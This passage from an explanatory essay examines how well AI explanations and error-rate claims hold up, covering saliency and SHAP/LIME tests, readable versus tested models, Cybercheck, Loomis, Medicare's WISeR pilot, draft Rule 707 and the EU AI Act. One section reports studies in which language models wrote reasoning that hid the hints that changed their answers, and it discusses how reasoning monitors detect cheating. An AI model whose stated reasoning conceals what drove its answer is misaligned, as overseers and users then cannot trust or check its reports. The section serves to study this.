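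Plain gradients, which measure the effect of small changes to each pixel, passed both tests, as did GradCAM, which highlights larger regions. Two popular methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, failed. Their maps stayed almost the same when the network's weights were random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A doctor could find such a map convincing because it outlines the organ, even if the network had learned nothing about organs.

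Later researchers questioned how much the weight test proves. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) argues that the choice of task can confound it, and describes tasks on which Guided BackProp does as well as plain gradients in a modified test. Researchers still use the test, but more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to a new method as one diagnostic among others and acknowledges its shortcomings. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) compiles published results for ten methods, nearly all of them from the 2018 experiments, and lists none for SHAP or LIME. Passing the test shows only that an explanation changes with the model, and the explanation could still describe the model badly.

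A stricter test needs a model whose workings are already known. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) used an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from selected pairs of features. Anyone can read each feature's importance directly from such a "glass-box" model. The researchers ran KernelSHAP and LIME on it as though it were opaque and compared the resulting feature rankings with the true ranking.

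Kendall's τ measures the agreement between two rankings, and is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. KernelSHAP reached 0.72 with 25 samples and 0.87 with 500. At 0.87, it put about 94% of pairs of features in the right order. LIME stayed at about 0.63, or 81% of pairs, however many samples it used, and its top ten features included only about six of the true top ten. These rankings describe the model's behaviour across many people, so they don't show how accurate an explanation is for any one person.

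Attributions can also depend on data preparation. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) grouped numerical inputs into bands and compared the explanations of 120 cases. With three bands of equal width, the typical SHAP explanation shifted by about 5% of its total, enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking. Some explanations changed substantially even though the prediction stayed the same. The top features didn't move, so someone who read only the first three would not have noticed the change.

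### Methods and models that disagree

Two methods of explaining the same prediction often give different reasons. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanations at work, and 21 said they often encountered such disagreements. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted towards refusal in one explanation and against it in another.

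The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with only seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods gave rankings that ran in opposite directions for at least some defendants. On news articles, most pairs agreed on the rank of fewer than a tenth of the top words. On photographs, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (rank correlation 0.90), while two gradient methods that scored single pixels had almost no correlation.

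A gradient measures the effect of a small change, while a Shapley value compares the case with a population, so disagreement between them doesn't prove that either method is wrong. A user still has to know which question to ask. When about 25 researchers and engineers were shown pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to choose.

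Changing the model can also change the reasons. Suppose a second developer predicts rearrest with a simple sum: 10%, plus 40 points for being under 25, plus 15 for a previous arrest. The four possible predictions are 10%, 25%, 50% and 65%. With a threshold of 60%, this model and the earlier one flag exactly the same people. For a model that is a weighted sum, the Shapley value of a feature is

φⱼ = wⱼ(xⱼ − average of xⱼ)

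so age gets 40 × (1 − 0.5) = 20 points and the arrest 15 × (1 − 0.5) = 7.5. The main reason is now the person's age, where the first model's was the arrest. Both explanations are correct, each for its own model.

Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared pairs of models that made the same yes-or-no predictions on 24 datasets. In 35.4% of pairs, the SHAP rankings clearly differed, with a rank correlation below 0.5. This figure depends on the cut-off and the mix of models. Rankings mostly agreed between models of the same type but often differed between tree-based and linear models. Two models that gave the same numerical output for every possible input would have identical Shapley values, so different explanations show that the models' outputs differ for some inputs, even if the test cases didn't expose it.

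Correlated features make the problem worse. If age and years since first arrest carry almost the same information, one well-fitted model may rely on the first and another on the second. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that in this situation no feature ranking can at once be faithful to each model, stay the same across equally good models, and order every feature. A developer can avoid the problem by reporting the two features as tied, but the ranking is then only partial.

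### What would change the output?

A person refused a loan may read an attribution as advice. Suppose a model uses only the number of credit cards an applicant holds, and the chance of approval rises up to four cards and then falls. An applicant with five cards has a 70% chance, against an average of 50%. Shapley values must add up to the difference, so the number of cards gets a value of +20 points. A sixth card would lower the applicant's chance of approval, but the applicant might conclude from the positive value that it would help.

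*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that the problem is general. SHAP and a related method, Integrated Gradients, both make the contributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, so the total depends on how the model behaves far from the case. For any attribution and any behaviour near the case, there is a model that produces both. Without further assumptions about the model, someone who sees only the attribution can't be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising a feature would raise the output. Linear models are an exception, but even for a family of simple curves with one input, the sign of the attribution was wrong at least a quarter of the time.

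The team also tested trained networks, in case they behave better than the theorem allows for. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to chance at predicting which direction of change would raise the output and at finding the features the output was sensitive to. Simpler methods that use only inputs near the case being explained, including LIME, sometimes did better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images.

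Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model again with the feature changed. In the loan example, someone would enter six cards and see that the approval probability falls. This answers the question directly, though checking many features takes many runs. The result shows only what the lender's software would do, not whether the applicant would repay.

### Do explanations help people catch mistakes?

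Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) note in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that most researchers score explanations by computer and seldom test them on people. They showed 200 participants charts that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, and highlighted the part of each chart that supposedly determined its class. The highlighting overlapped with the part that actually determined the class by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. After 20 practice charts with feedback, participants predicted the AI's answer on 20 more.

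Participants did worse with 70% or 55% overlap than with fully correct highlighting, but 55% was no worse than 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted well above chance. Some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI used. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and in practice users don't know whether they are.

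This experiment measured whether people could predict the AI's answers, not whether they could tell when those answers were wrong. The evidence on whether explanations help people notice wrong answers is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether or not it was right, and others in which explanations reduced misplaced reliance.

Seeing how a model works can even make people worse at catching its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Participants who saw a simple model's equation were better at predicting its output, but worse at noticing when it badly mispriced an unusual apartment. The extra detail may have distracted them.

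Explanations seem to work better when they make the answer easier to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), had people solve mazes with advice from a simulated AI. On hard mazes, people followed wrong advice less often when the explanation made checking the advice much easier than solving the maze. *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions* (2025) tested explanations that give people similar examples to compare with the case. Choosing the examples by their important features moderately improved non-experts' ability to judge whether a classification was right.

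### Language models that give their reasons

A language model can write out its reasoning before or after an answer, and caseworkers may find this easier to follow than a list of numbers. Researchers call the reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. They can't observe this directly, so they usually change something that shouldn't matter and check whether it appears in the reasoning.

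In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues added remarks to multiple-choice questions to suggest that the user favoured a particular answer. When the suggested answer was wrong, the models' accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. Of 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, only one mentioned the suggestion, and the others gave plausible reasons for the wrong choice.

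Models that write long reasoning before they answer have given more faithful explanations, but they still usually fail to mention a hint that changed their answer. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., Anthropic, 2025) compared models' answers to each question with and without a hint and counted only the cases in which the hint changed the answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of those cases in which the model mentioned the hint. It averaged 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek's R1.

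These rates don't mean that the reasoning was irrelevant in the remaining cases. A model can easily use a hint without writing anything down, but it may have to write out its steps when a problem needs many of them, and the text is then harder to separate from the process that produces the answer. OpenAI researchers use the term monitorability for how well someone can detect properties of a model's behaviour, such as cheating, from what it writes and does. Their paper *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) found that monitors that could read the model's reasoning did better than monitors limited to its actions and final answers. But in September 2026 OpenAI reported that monitorability had fallen in GPT-6 Astra, so good results from an older model can't be assumed to hold for its successor.

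Reasoning can be faithful and still wrong. A model might misread a date, report that it relied on the date, and reach the wrong conclusion. If a person can check the reasoning, it can be useful even when it is unfaithful. For example, if the model flags a letter because "page 2 describes a scan that is not on file", the caseworker can check page 2 and the file, so it hardly matters whether the model reached its answer that way.

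This works much less well when the model finds nothing. To check the claim that a letter contains no new medical evidence, the caseworker has to read the whole letter, and missing such evidence was the error the office most wanted to avoid. Clinical summaries have the same weakness, because a doctor can check each statement against the record but has to read the record itself to find what is missing. Mukundan and colleagues cite an evaluation of 100 emergency visits in which 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained invented information and 47% left out something clinically relevant, although the average potential harm was low.

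### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) against using post hoc explanations to make up for a model's opacity. An explanation that matched an opaque model for every input would be a copy of the model, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also denies that opaque models are usually more accurate when the inputs are meaningful facts such as age and previous offences. In one of her examples, a short rule based on age, sex and previous offences predicts rearrest in a Florida county about as accurately as COMPAS. Such a rule also lets a defendant notice if the court has entered the wrong number of offences.

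Bin Tareaf and colleagues recently trained ten types of model to identify people who had had a heart attack, using a US health survey with 442,067 respondents. The glass-box model's AUC was 0.843, and the others, which included two large pretrained models for tabular data, ranged from 0.840 to 0.844. One of the pretrained models took about 19 minutes to score a set of cases that the glass-box model scored in a tenth of a second. The study is good evidence that a glass-box model can match opaque ones on questionnaires and similar records, but it doesn't show that this holds for X-rays, where the inputs are pixels.

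Their results also show that a readable model can still benefit from leakage. Adding two inputs, a previous diagnosis of angina or coronary heart disease and a chest scan, raised the AUC of every model, including the glass-box model, by about 0.05. Both inputs are a form of leakage because they tend to follow a heart problem that doctors already know about. The researchers identified them from medical knowledge before fitting any model.

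At a single threshold, the glass-box model detected 89% of the men's heart attacks and 75% of the women's. An opaque model had almost the same gap, and the team found both gaps by counting errors. The glass-box model's readable structure helped explain its gap by showing that sex affected the prediction through its combinations with age, general health and smoking. Deleting all the terms that involved sex still left a gap of about 4 points, while editing the model more carefully reduced it to 1 point. But using a different threshold for each sex worked about as well, and that can be done with an opaque model too.

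The strongest example for Rudin's side is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana et al., 2015) describes how a readable, rule-based model in the project learned that asthma lowered the risk of death. The pattern was real, because hospitals gave asthma patients with pneumonia intensive care, which improved their survival. Sending these patients home as low-risk would have deprived them of that care. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the doctors did not use them on patients because they feared the networks had learned the same pattern.

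This mistake would have improved the model's score on a held-out test, because the test patients had received the same intensive care. It might also have improved the score on records from another hospital, since doctors there probably also treated asthma patients more intensively. Reading the model revealed the danger before anyone relied on its predictions to send patients home.

Only someone with medical knowledge could recognise the rule as dangerous. A post hoc explanation of an opaque model can similarly expose a shortcut, such as when a saliency map highlights the chest drain, but it is less dependable if nobody knows what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues tested several types of explanation on models with deliberately planted shortcuts. The explanations did poorly when the user did not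 already suspect the shortcut, especially when it was hard to see, like a slight blur in the background. A suspicious explanation is therefore a good reason to run a further test, for example on patients without drains, but an explanation that shows nothing suspicious is weak evidence that no shortcut exists.

### The case for tested models

The philosopher and bioethicist Alex John London argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019) that medicine should put accuracy before explanation. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone understood how it worked. Medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, so a plausible mechanism can be a worse guide than careful testing. Insisting on explanations could deprive patients of a more accurate tool.

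In *Who Is Afraid of Black Box Algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) use computational reliabilism to reach a similar conclusion. They argue that using a second algorithm to explain the first doesn't remove the problem of trust, because the user then needs a reason to trust the explanation. The tests of SHAP and LIME support this. Durán and Jongsma would base trust on evidence that the process is reliable, such as validation and a record of past successes, though they add that a reliable output doesn't by itself settle what a doctor ought to do.

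Reliabilists argue that users may rely on a model without understanding it if someone has shown that it is reliable. For many deployed models, nobody has shown this, so the argument doesn't support using them. Experts' estimates of the error rate of Britain's visa test ranged from 1% to 30%, so a reliabilist would have had no grounds to accept its results. Even a published figure may not be enough, since the pneumothorax model's overall AUC hid its poor performance on patients without a drain.

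The comparison with drugs has the same limits. A drug's approval specifies the condition and the dose, and every tablet contains the same molecule, whereas a model may behave differently after it is retrained. Randomised trials can show that an opaque system helps patients, as Mukundan and colleagues point out, but the result applies to the combination of model, staff and workflow in the trial.

A reliabilist could correctly object that, in the asthma example, nobody had shown the model to be reliable for deciding whom to send home, only for predicting deaths under existing care. But the developers first had to notice that difference, which they did by reading the model's rules. Reading the rules is most valuable when the test data have the same blind spot as the model, because testing then won't reveal the problem.

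For decisions based on ordinary records, an institution can often satisfy both sides by choosing a readable model and measuring its error rate. The choice is harder when an opaque model scores clearly better. London's argument is convincing if the tests cover the patients and the decision at issue. If they don't, the extra accuracy could come from a shortcut, and the case for a readable model is much stronger.

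Wood and Rebera (2026) argue in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* that people with good character, well-trained judgement and a minimum of knowledge about an opaque system can use it responsibly, because they notice features of a situation that no rule covers. Their examples are mainly military. In one, a system wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat, and the operator looks at the video and sees that there is no weapon.

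The operator in this example can correct the system without an explanation or an error rate, because the video provides independent evidence within seconds. A probation officer who doubts a score of 8 has to wait up to two years to learn whether police rearrest the person, and can't build reliable intuitions about the score from such slow and patchy feedback. Wood and Rebera also describe judgement as a finite resource. An officer with a hundred cases can't examine each one closely, and needs error rates for different kinds of case to decide which scores to question.

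## Who can answer for an output that nobody can check

Suppose a benefits office refuses a claim because its model found no new medical evidence in the claimant's letter. Holding the office to account takes four steps. Someone at the office states the reason for the refusal. Someone else, such as a tribunal, tests that reason and finds a hospital report on page 3 of the letter. An investigator traces the mistake to its source, perhaps a scanner that cut the letter off after two pages. The office then remedies the mistake by paying the claimant, fixing the scanner and rereading the other letters the scanner cut short.

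An unexplained output stops this process at the first step. If the model had returned only a fraud score of 83, the claimant would have had nothing specific to dispute, and nobody would have known to check the scanner.

When the error rate is unknown, the office can still state a reason, but a tribunal can't test how much weight the output deserves. Civil courts and tribunals commonly ask whether something is more likely true than not. The fraud alarm in the earlier example was right 90% of the time in one office and about 8% of the time in another, so it met that standard only in the first. A tribunal that knows neither the model's error rates nor the share of fraudulent claims can't tell whether an alarm meets the standard.

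An unknown error rate also makes mistakes harder to remedy. An office can reverse one refusal without knowing the rate, but it can't tell how many other people it has wronged. For Britain's visa test, experts' estimates implied anywhere from about 340 to 10,000 wrong results.

A claimant needs reasons for a refusal even when the system's error rate is known. If 5% of refusals are wrong, she still has to show that hers is one of them, and for that she needs a stated reason she can check against her own records.

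### Developer, buyer and operator

Even when someone finds an error, it may be unclear who should answer for it, because everyone involved may have a truthful explanation. Suppose the letter-reading model misses evidence in a Spanish letter. The developer points out that nearly all the training letters were in English. The office replies that the developer advertised 95% accuracy and never mentioned language. The caseworker says that managers told staff to follow the model and allowed two minutes per letter.

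Cooper, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, examine how this happens. One of them, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, had described four barriers to accountability for ordinary software in 1996, and they argue that machine learning makes each of them worse:

- Many hands. One team collects the data, another labels them, a third trains a general model, a fourth adapts it, and the customer sets the threshold. No single person made the decision that caused the harm.
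- Bugs. Programmers have long treated some faults as inevitable. With a trained model, developers can also describe a mistake as part of its expected error rate, so that nobody investigates the particular case.
- The computer as scapegoat. Staff blame the system, which can't answer for anything.
- Ownership without liability. Companies claim property rights in their software while their contracts disclaim responsibility for what it does.

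Amazon, for example, disputed the ACLU's test of Rekognition by blaming the threshold the testers had used, although that threshold was the product's default setting.

A written statement of the model's valid domain would settle many such disputes. If the domain excludes Spanish letters, the office misused the model. If it includes them with a stated error rate of 5% and the real rate is 40%, the developer's claim was wrong. If the software marked the letter as outside the domain and the caseworker accepted the answer anyway, the caseworker is at fault, or whoever allowed two minutes per letter. Without such a statement, each party can honestly say that it had no reason to expect the error.

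### Cybercheck's percentages

Global Intelligence, a Canadian company, sells police forces a product called Cybercheck. The company says it uses machine learning to search publicly available data for traces of a person's devices, and so can place that person at a specific location and time. Tim Stelloh of NBC News reported in *An AI tool used in thousands of criminal cases is facing legal challenges* (2024) that, by the company's count, police had used it in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 US states.

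Cybercheck's reports in murder cases have given accuracy figures such as 97.25%. That figure might be the share of past reports that proved correct or the software's confidence score for one match, but a jury could easily take it to mean a 97.25% chance that the defendant was at the scene. Each of these would need different evidence. If it is a measured rate, someone must have checked at least 109 cases with known answers, since no smaller number can produce 97.25% to two decimal places. If it is a confidence score, someone would have to show that it is calibrated by comparing many such scores with where people really were.

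Even a correct error rate could mislead someone who doesn't know how many people the software checked. Suppose it checked 2,000 people with some link to a neighbourhood, only one of whom was at the scene. If it wrongly placed 2.75% of the others there, that would be about 55 people.

Stelloh describes two rulings from 2023. A New York judge excluded Cybercheck evidence because prosecutors had not shown that it was reliable or well accepted. An Ohio judge excluded a Cybercheck analysis because the company's founder refused to disclose the method. Neither judge found that Cybercheck's locations were false, and trial judges' decisions don't bind other courts. Defence lawyers have also accused the founder of giving false testimony about his expertise and about where police had used the tool, but neither ruling was based on that accusation.

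Exclusion protected the defendants in those two cases because their lawyers challenged the evidence and a judge required an answer. It gives much less protection to a suspect who pleads guilty after seeing a report that gives a figure of 97.25%, because the evidence may never come before a judge.

### The Loomis warning

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that a judge could consider a COMPAS score at sentencing even though the defendant couldn't see how the tool had produced it, provided that the score did not determine the sentence. The court pointed out that Loomis could check the answers and public records that went into his assessment. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

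The Wisconsin court also required any presentence report with a COMPAS score to carry written warnings. One is that the company treats its method as a trade secret and does not disclose how it weighs the factors. Another is that nobody had completed a validation study on a Wisconsin population.

These warnings disclose both problems but don't solve either. A defendant who checks the inputs can find a wrong conviction date, but can't learn how often a correctly calculated score misleads. The court noted that other states had validated the tool and cited New York's 2012 study, but that study covered people on probation in New York and used a customised version of COMPAS. A Wisconsin judge who reads the warning learns that the error rate for local defendants is unknown, but still doesn't know how far to discount the score.

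### Medicare's prior-authorisation pilot

Traditional Medicare, the US federal health insurance for people aged 65 or over and people with disabilities, rarely made doctors ask for approval before treating a patient. In January 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs it, began a six-year pilot called WISeR in six states. It covers 13 services, including steroid injections for back pain, according to CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* (2026). The government had a reason to look harder at some of them, because its health inspector general had warned that spending on skin substitutes, one of the 13, rose nearly 700% in two years.

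In each state, a private vendor uses AI to help compare requests with Medicare's existing coverage rules. Financial Express' *US Medicare is testing AI to review care* explains that doctors can also treat the patient first and let the vendor review the claim before Medicare pays. Mondaq's *WISeR Under Scrutiny* (2026) quotes a CMS statement that licensed clinicians determine every recommendation not to pay.

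The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 to obtain records of the pilot. It published a first set in September and more than 800 further pages on 27 October (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026, *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*). EFF says the first set shows delays, denials of care and reports of harm to patients. TechTarget's *CMS prior auth pilot shrinks service use amid public backlash* reports that the first set also includes requests for information or for corrective action plans, which CMS sent to at least four of the six vendors within three months. CMS complained of late responses, technical failures and poor communication with doctors.

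So CMS was questioning its vendors about speed and service. The published accounts of the records give no measured rate of wrong refusals.

HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New Report*, written by campaigners who want to end the pilot, gives one Washington State contractor's approval rate as 47% up to 30 March. According to the same newsletter's *AI Gatekeepers in Medicare*, federal and company officials estimated that 62% of requests in Texas won approval on the first try. Either rate could include many wrong refusals or very few. If half of the requests didn't meet Medicare's rules, for example, an approval rate of 47% would be about right.

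Appeals don't establish the error rate either. Suppose a vendor refuses 500 requests, 100 of the patients appeal, and 80 of them win. If the appeals are decided correctly, at least 80 refusals were wrong. But the other 400 patients never appealed, so the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 80 to 480. Independent clinicians could narrow that range by reviewing a random sample of refusals without knowing the vendor's decision. They would also need to sample approvals, because a wrong approval rarely leads to a complaint.

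Use of the targeted services fell by about 20% in the pilot's six states compared with the others, according to a research letter in the medical journal *JAMA* reported by TechTarget. The researchers couldn't tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or needed, and CMS's spending would fall by the same amount in both cases.

A wrong refusal is also hard to trace to its cause. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *New More Perfect Union Video Exposes How AI Is Being Used* describes a veteran in Washington State who couldn't walk because of back pain. The vendor refused his injection, and getting it approved took another four weeks. The reversal doesn't show whether the software misread his records, his clinic left out a document, or a reviewer applied the rule too strictly. Cohere Health, the Texas vendor, says its technology only automates approvals and never denies care. Critics reply that busy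 clinicians tend to accept whatever the software flags. Testing either claim would require a log of what the software recommended for each request and how often the clinician disagreed.

The pilot also involves many parties. The data firm Palantir is one of four companies in the consortium behind Arizona's vendor, and journalists had to work through a series of holding companies to find out who owns Washington's. According to the newsletter's account of the EFF records, the vendors keep up to 25% of the savings from each denial, and CMS's actuary warned that this gave them "an incentive to deny as many claims as possible". That incentive makes it more important to measure the error rate independently, though it doesn't prove that any refusals were wrong.

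No court has settled these questions in EFF's case, which is about access to records, not whether any refusal was right. The one official finding against the pilot is procedural. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, determined that CMS should have submitted the programme to Congress before starting it (Fu, 2026, *Medicare AI program made them suffer in pain. Now they want answers*).

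### A draft rule of evidence

American federal courts already test the reliability of expert testimony under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence. If an expert relies on a model, the judge can examine the model as part of the expert's method. But a party might instead call a witness who ran a facial recognition program without knowing how it works. It is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to that output, and the other side can't cross-examine the software.

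The judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules proposed a new Rule 707 to close this gap, and published it for comment in August 2025. The response was divided. Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, 3 supported the rule without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the revised draft that the committee preferred at its meeting in May. When a party offers AI output without an expert, and the same conclusion from a person would count as expert testimony, that party would have to show that the output:

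1. will help the judge or jury;
2. is based on sufficient facts or data;
3. comes from reliable principles and methods;
4. reflects a reliable application of those methods to the facts of the case.

These tests come from Rule 702. Normally the party would have to provide an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In "exceptional circumstances" the judge could accept other proof of reliability. The party would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

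A committee note, which judges would use as guidance, gives more detail. A judge would usually ask whether the training data represent the population in the case and whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances. The judge would also consider what records the system keeps, whether someone can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators and the opposing party have access to the system. With the first two questions, the judge would come close to asking for the system's valid domain.

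According to the note, if nobody can explain how the process reached its result, the judge should usually find that the party has not proved the process reliable. The party can overcome this by having an expert describe how the developer trained the system and by showing, for instance through validation studies, that it has a low error rate. If a party offers an output without an expert, convincing validation tests and objective studies might substitute for one, but such cases will probably be rare, also according to the note.

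This is a sensible compromise between the arguments for readable models and for tested ones, because opacity counts against the evidence but good enough testing can outweigh it. But the draft gives no figure for a low error rate and doesn't say which kind of error matters. A judge would have to apply the exception together with the question about similar circumstances. A face-matching program that is wrong on 1% of passport photographs does not, on that basis, qualify for the exception when the picture is blurred and taken at night.

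The proposal drew several objections. The Department of Justice told the committee in May that it would prefer no rule at all. It argued that judges can already require experts, and that although parties were expected to offer AI output without one, this had not yet happened. A federal public defender replied that such evidence was already coming into her colleagues' cases, though neither side gave a count. She did not object to software that only copies the contents of a phone, but wanted the reliability tests to apply when an AI tool then infers patterns or relationships from the copy.

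Critics also object to the rule's scope and cost. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports a concern that the first version, which covered all "machine-generated" evidence, would apply to location data and surveillance footage that courts routinely admit. It also reports that paying for experts could disadvantage poorer litigants. The Washington Legal Foundation's *In re Proposed Rule of Evidence 707* (2026) supports the aim of keeping unreliable AI evidence from juries but argues that the rule's text would let more of it in. According to the minutes attached to Furman's report, some critics feared that the rule would let courts admit AI output without an expert. The revised draft partly addresses this by normally requiring one. Testimony at a January hearing of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) urged the committee to write standards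 specifically for machines instead of borrowing vocabulary meant for human experts.

In May the committee decided unanimously to study the draft further with technical experts and practising lawyers. They met in Boston on 15 October. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, reports that the panellists struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software, and mentions no decision on the rule. On 3 November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) reported that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. The draft has no legal force, and the committee had already agreed that the revised version would need another round of public comment.

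Even if the rule had been in effect, it probably would not have changed any of the three cases. Cybercheck's founder testified about his own product in state courts, so a federal rule for evidence offered without an expert would not have applied directly, although some states copy the federal rules. The judge used Loomis's score at sentencing, where the federal evidence rules mostly don't apply. Medicare's vendors review requests outside court.

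### The duties in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act takes a different approach and puts duties on the companies and institutions involved before any dispute begins. It treats certain uses as high-risk, including many in policing, employment and decisions about public benefits. The Act calls the company that supplies a system the provider, and the organisation that uses it the deployer. Four of its articles bear on reliability and explanation:

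| Article | Main requirement | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Training, validation and test data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors | Authorities, in the technical documentation |
| 13 | Instructions must give the purpose, the tested accuracy and known circumstances that may affect it | The deployer |
| 15 | The system must have an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and the provider must declare the accuracy and how it was measured | The deployer, in the instructions |
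| 86 | A person whom a decision seriously affects can obtain an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | The affected person, from the deployer |

Article 10 also requires providers to state their assumptions about what the data measure. A provider that uses arrests as a proxy for crimes would have to say so, which would at least make the question of construct validity explicit. The data must also suit the place and setting in which deployers will use the system. Under Article 15, robustness includes resilience to errors and faults in the system or its surroundings.

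Together, Articles 13 and 15 require most of a reliability statement: what the system is for, how accurate it is and under what conditions, and, where appropriate, how well it performs for specific groups. They set no minimum accuracy. The "appropriate" level depends on the system's purpose, and for most high-risk uses outside biometrics the provider assesses its own compliance. A provider could declare an overall accuracy of 95% without having looked for a hidden group on which the model fails.

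Article 86 gives a right to the reasons for a decision but doesn't mention the error rate. A claimant could learn that a model flagged her application and that a caseworker relied on the flag, without learning how often such flags are wrong. She might find the declared accuracy in a public EU database, where providers must file their instructions. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control are exempt from this, so a suspect or an asylum seeker couldn't look up the figure there. The explanation may also come from a post hoc method that describes the model badly, and Article 86 sets no test for whether the explanation is faithful to the model.

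Most of these duties do not apply yet. The EU planned to apply the high-risk requirements from August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and employment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. Until December 2027, a benefits office can buy a model from a provider that has no duty under Articles 13 and 15 to state its accuracy, though data protection law and other existing rules still apply.

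### Accounting for the choice to use a model

Joshua Kroll, a computer scientist, argues in *The Fallacy of Inscrutability* (2018) that institutions should not escape responsibility by calling a system inscrutable. People build software for a purpose, make assumptions and choices as they build it, and decide when it is good enough to use. Somebody can explain each of these decisions even if nobody can explain a particular output. Kroll therefore wants policy to focus on disclosing these assumptions and decisions rather than on explaining everything a system does.

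Testing Cybercheck this way would avoid much of the argument over trade secrets, because the company would not have to reveal its code. An independent tester could recruit volunteers whose phones had recorded their movements, give the company their names and a list of times, and compare its answers with the recordings. The company would have to state beforehand what counts as a correct location, and the volunteers would have to resemble the people police ask about. A prosecutor could then tell the jury how often the tool gives a wrong location.

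For the Medicare pilot, CMS would have to state which errors it considered acceptable before it signed the contracts, what evidence persuaded it that each vendor met that standard, and who made the decision. According to CBS News, executives at some vendors said they were still adding features in the spring, months after the pilot had begun, so CMS would also need to say which version it had judged adequate.

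This is demanding. The benefits office in the earlier example would have to write down the model's purpose, its valid domain, the maximum share of relevant letters it may miss, and the test that showed it stayed within that limit. A named manager would have to accept the result. The office would need to keep the exact version of the model and a log of every output, so that an investigator could rerun a disputed case. When the supplier updated the model, the office would have to decide again whether it was adequate. Many institutions lack the staff to do this, and an institution that can't judge the evidence isn't in a position to declare a model adequate.

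*Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll et al., 2017) describes a technical way for an agency to prove that it applied the same secret rule to everyone. The agency first publishes a cryptographic commitment, which fixes the rule without revealing it. With each decision, it supplies a mathematical proof that the committed rule, run on that person's data, gives the stated result. These proofs would expose an official who changed the rule for one applicant, but they wouldn't show whether the rule is any good, since an agency can consistently apply a formula with a 30% error rate.

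Kroll's approach works best where the institution's main duty is to make good decisions overall. A hospital that uses a model to choose which X-rays a radiologist reads first can answer for using it by showing that urgent cases get attention sooner, including those without a chest drain. The approach is less satisfactory for a defendant whom a court sends to prison. Even if the court had documented every design choice and knew the error rate, the judge would still owe the defendant reasons, as Chesterman argues. The judge could give reasons independent of the model, or use a rule that the defendant can read and dispute.

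## How many test cases an error-rate claim needs

A benefits office that is responsible for its letter-reading model has to state the largest share of relevant letters the model is allowed to miss, and run a test that supports this figure. A few hundred test cases without an error can support a claim of fewer than one error in 100, but no practical amount of testing could support a claim of fewer than one in a billion.

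### The zero-failure rule

Suppose a model is wrong on a share p of cases. It gets n independent cases right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If a test of n cases finds no errors, the tester can rule out any value of p that would have made this result unlikely. The usual cut-off for "unlikely" is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

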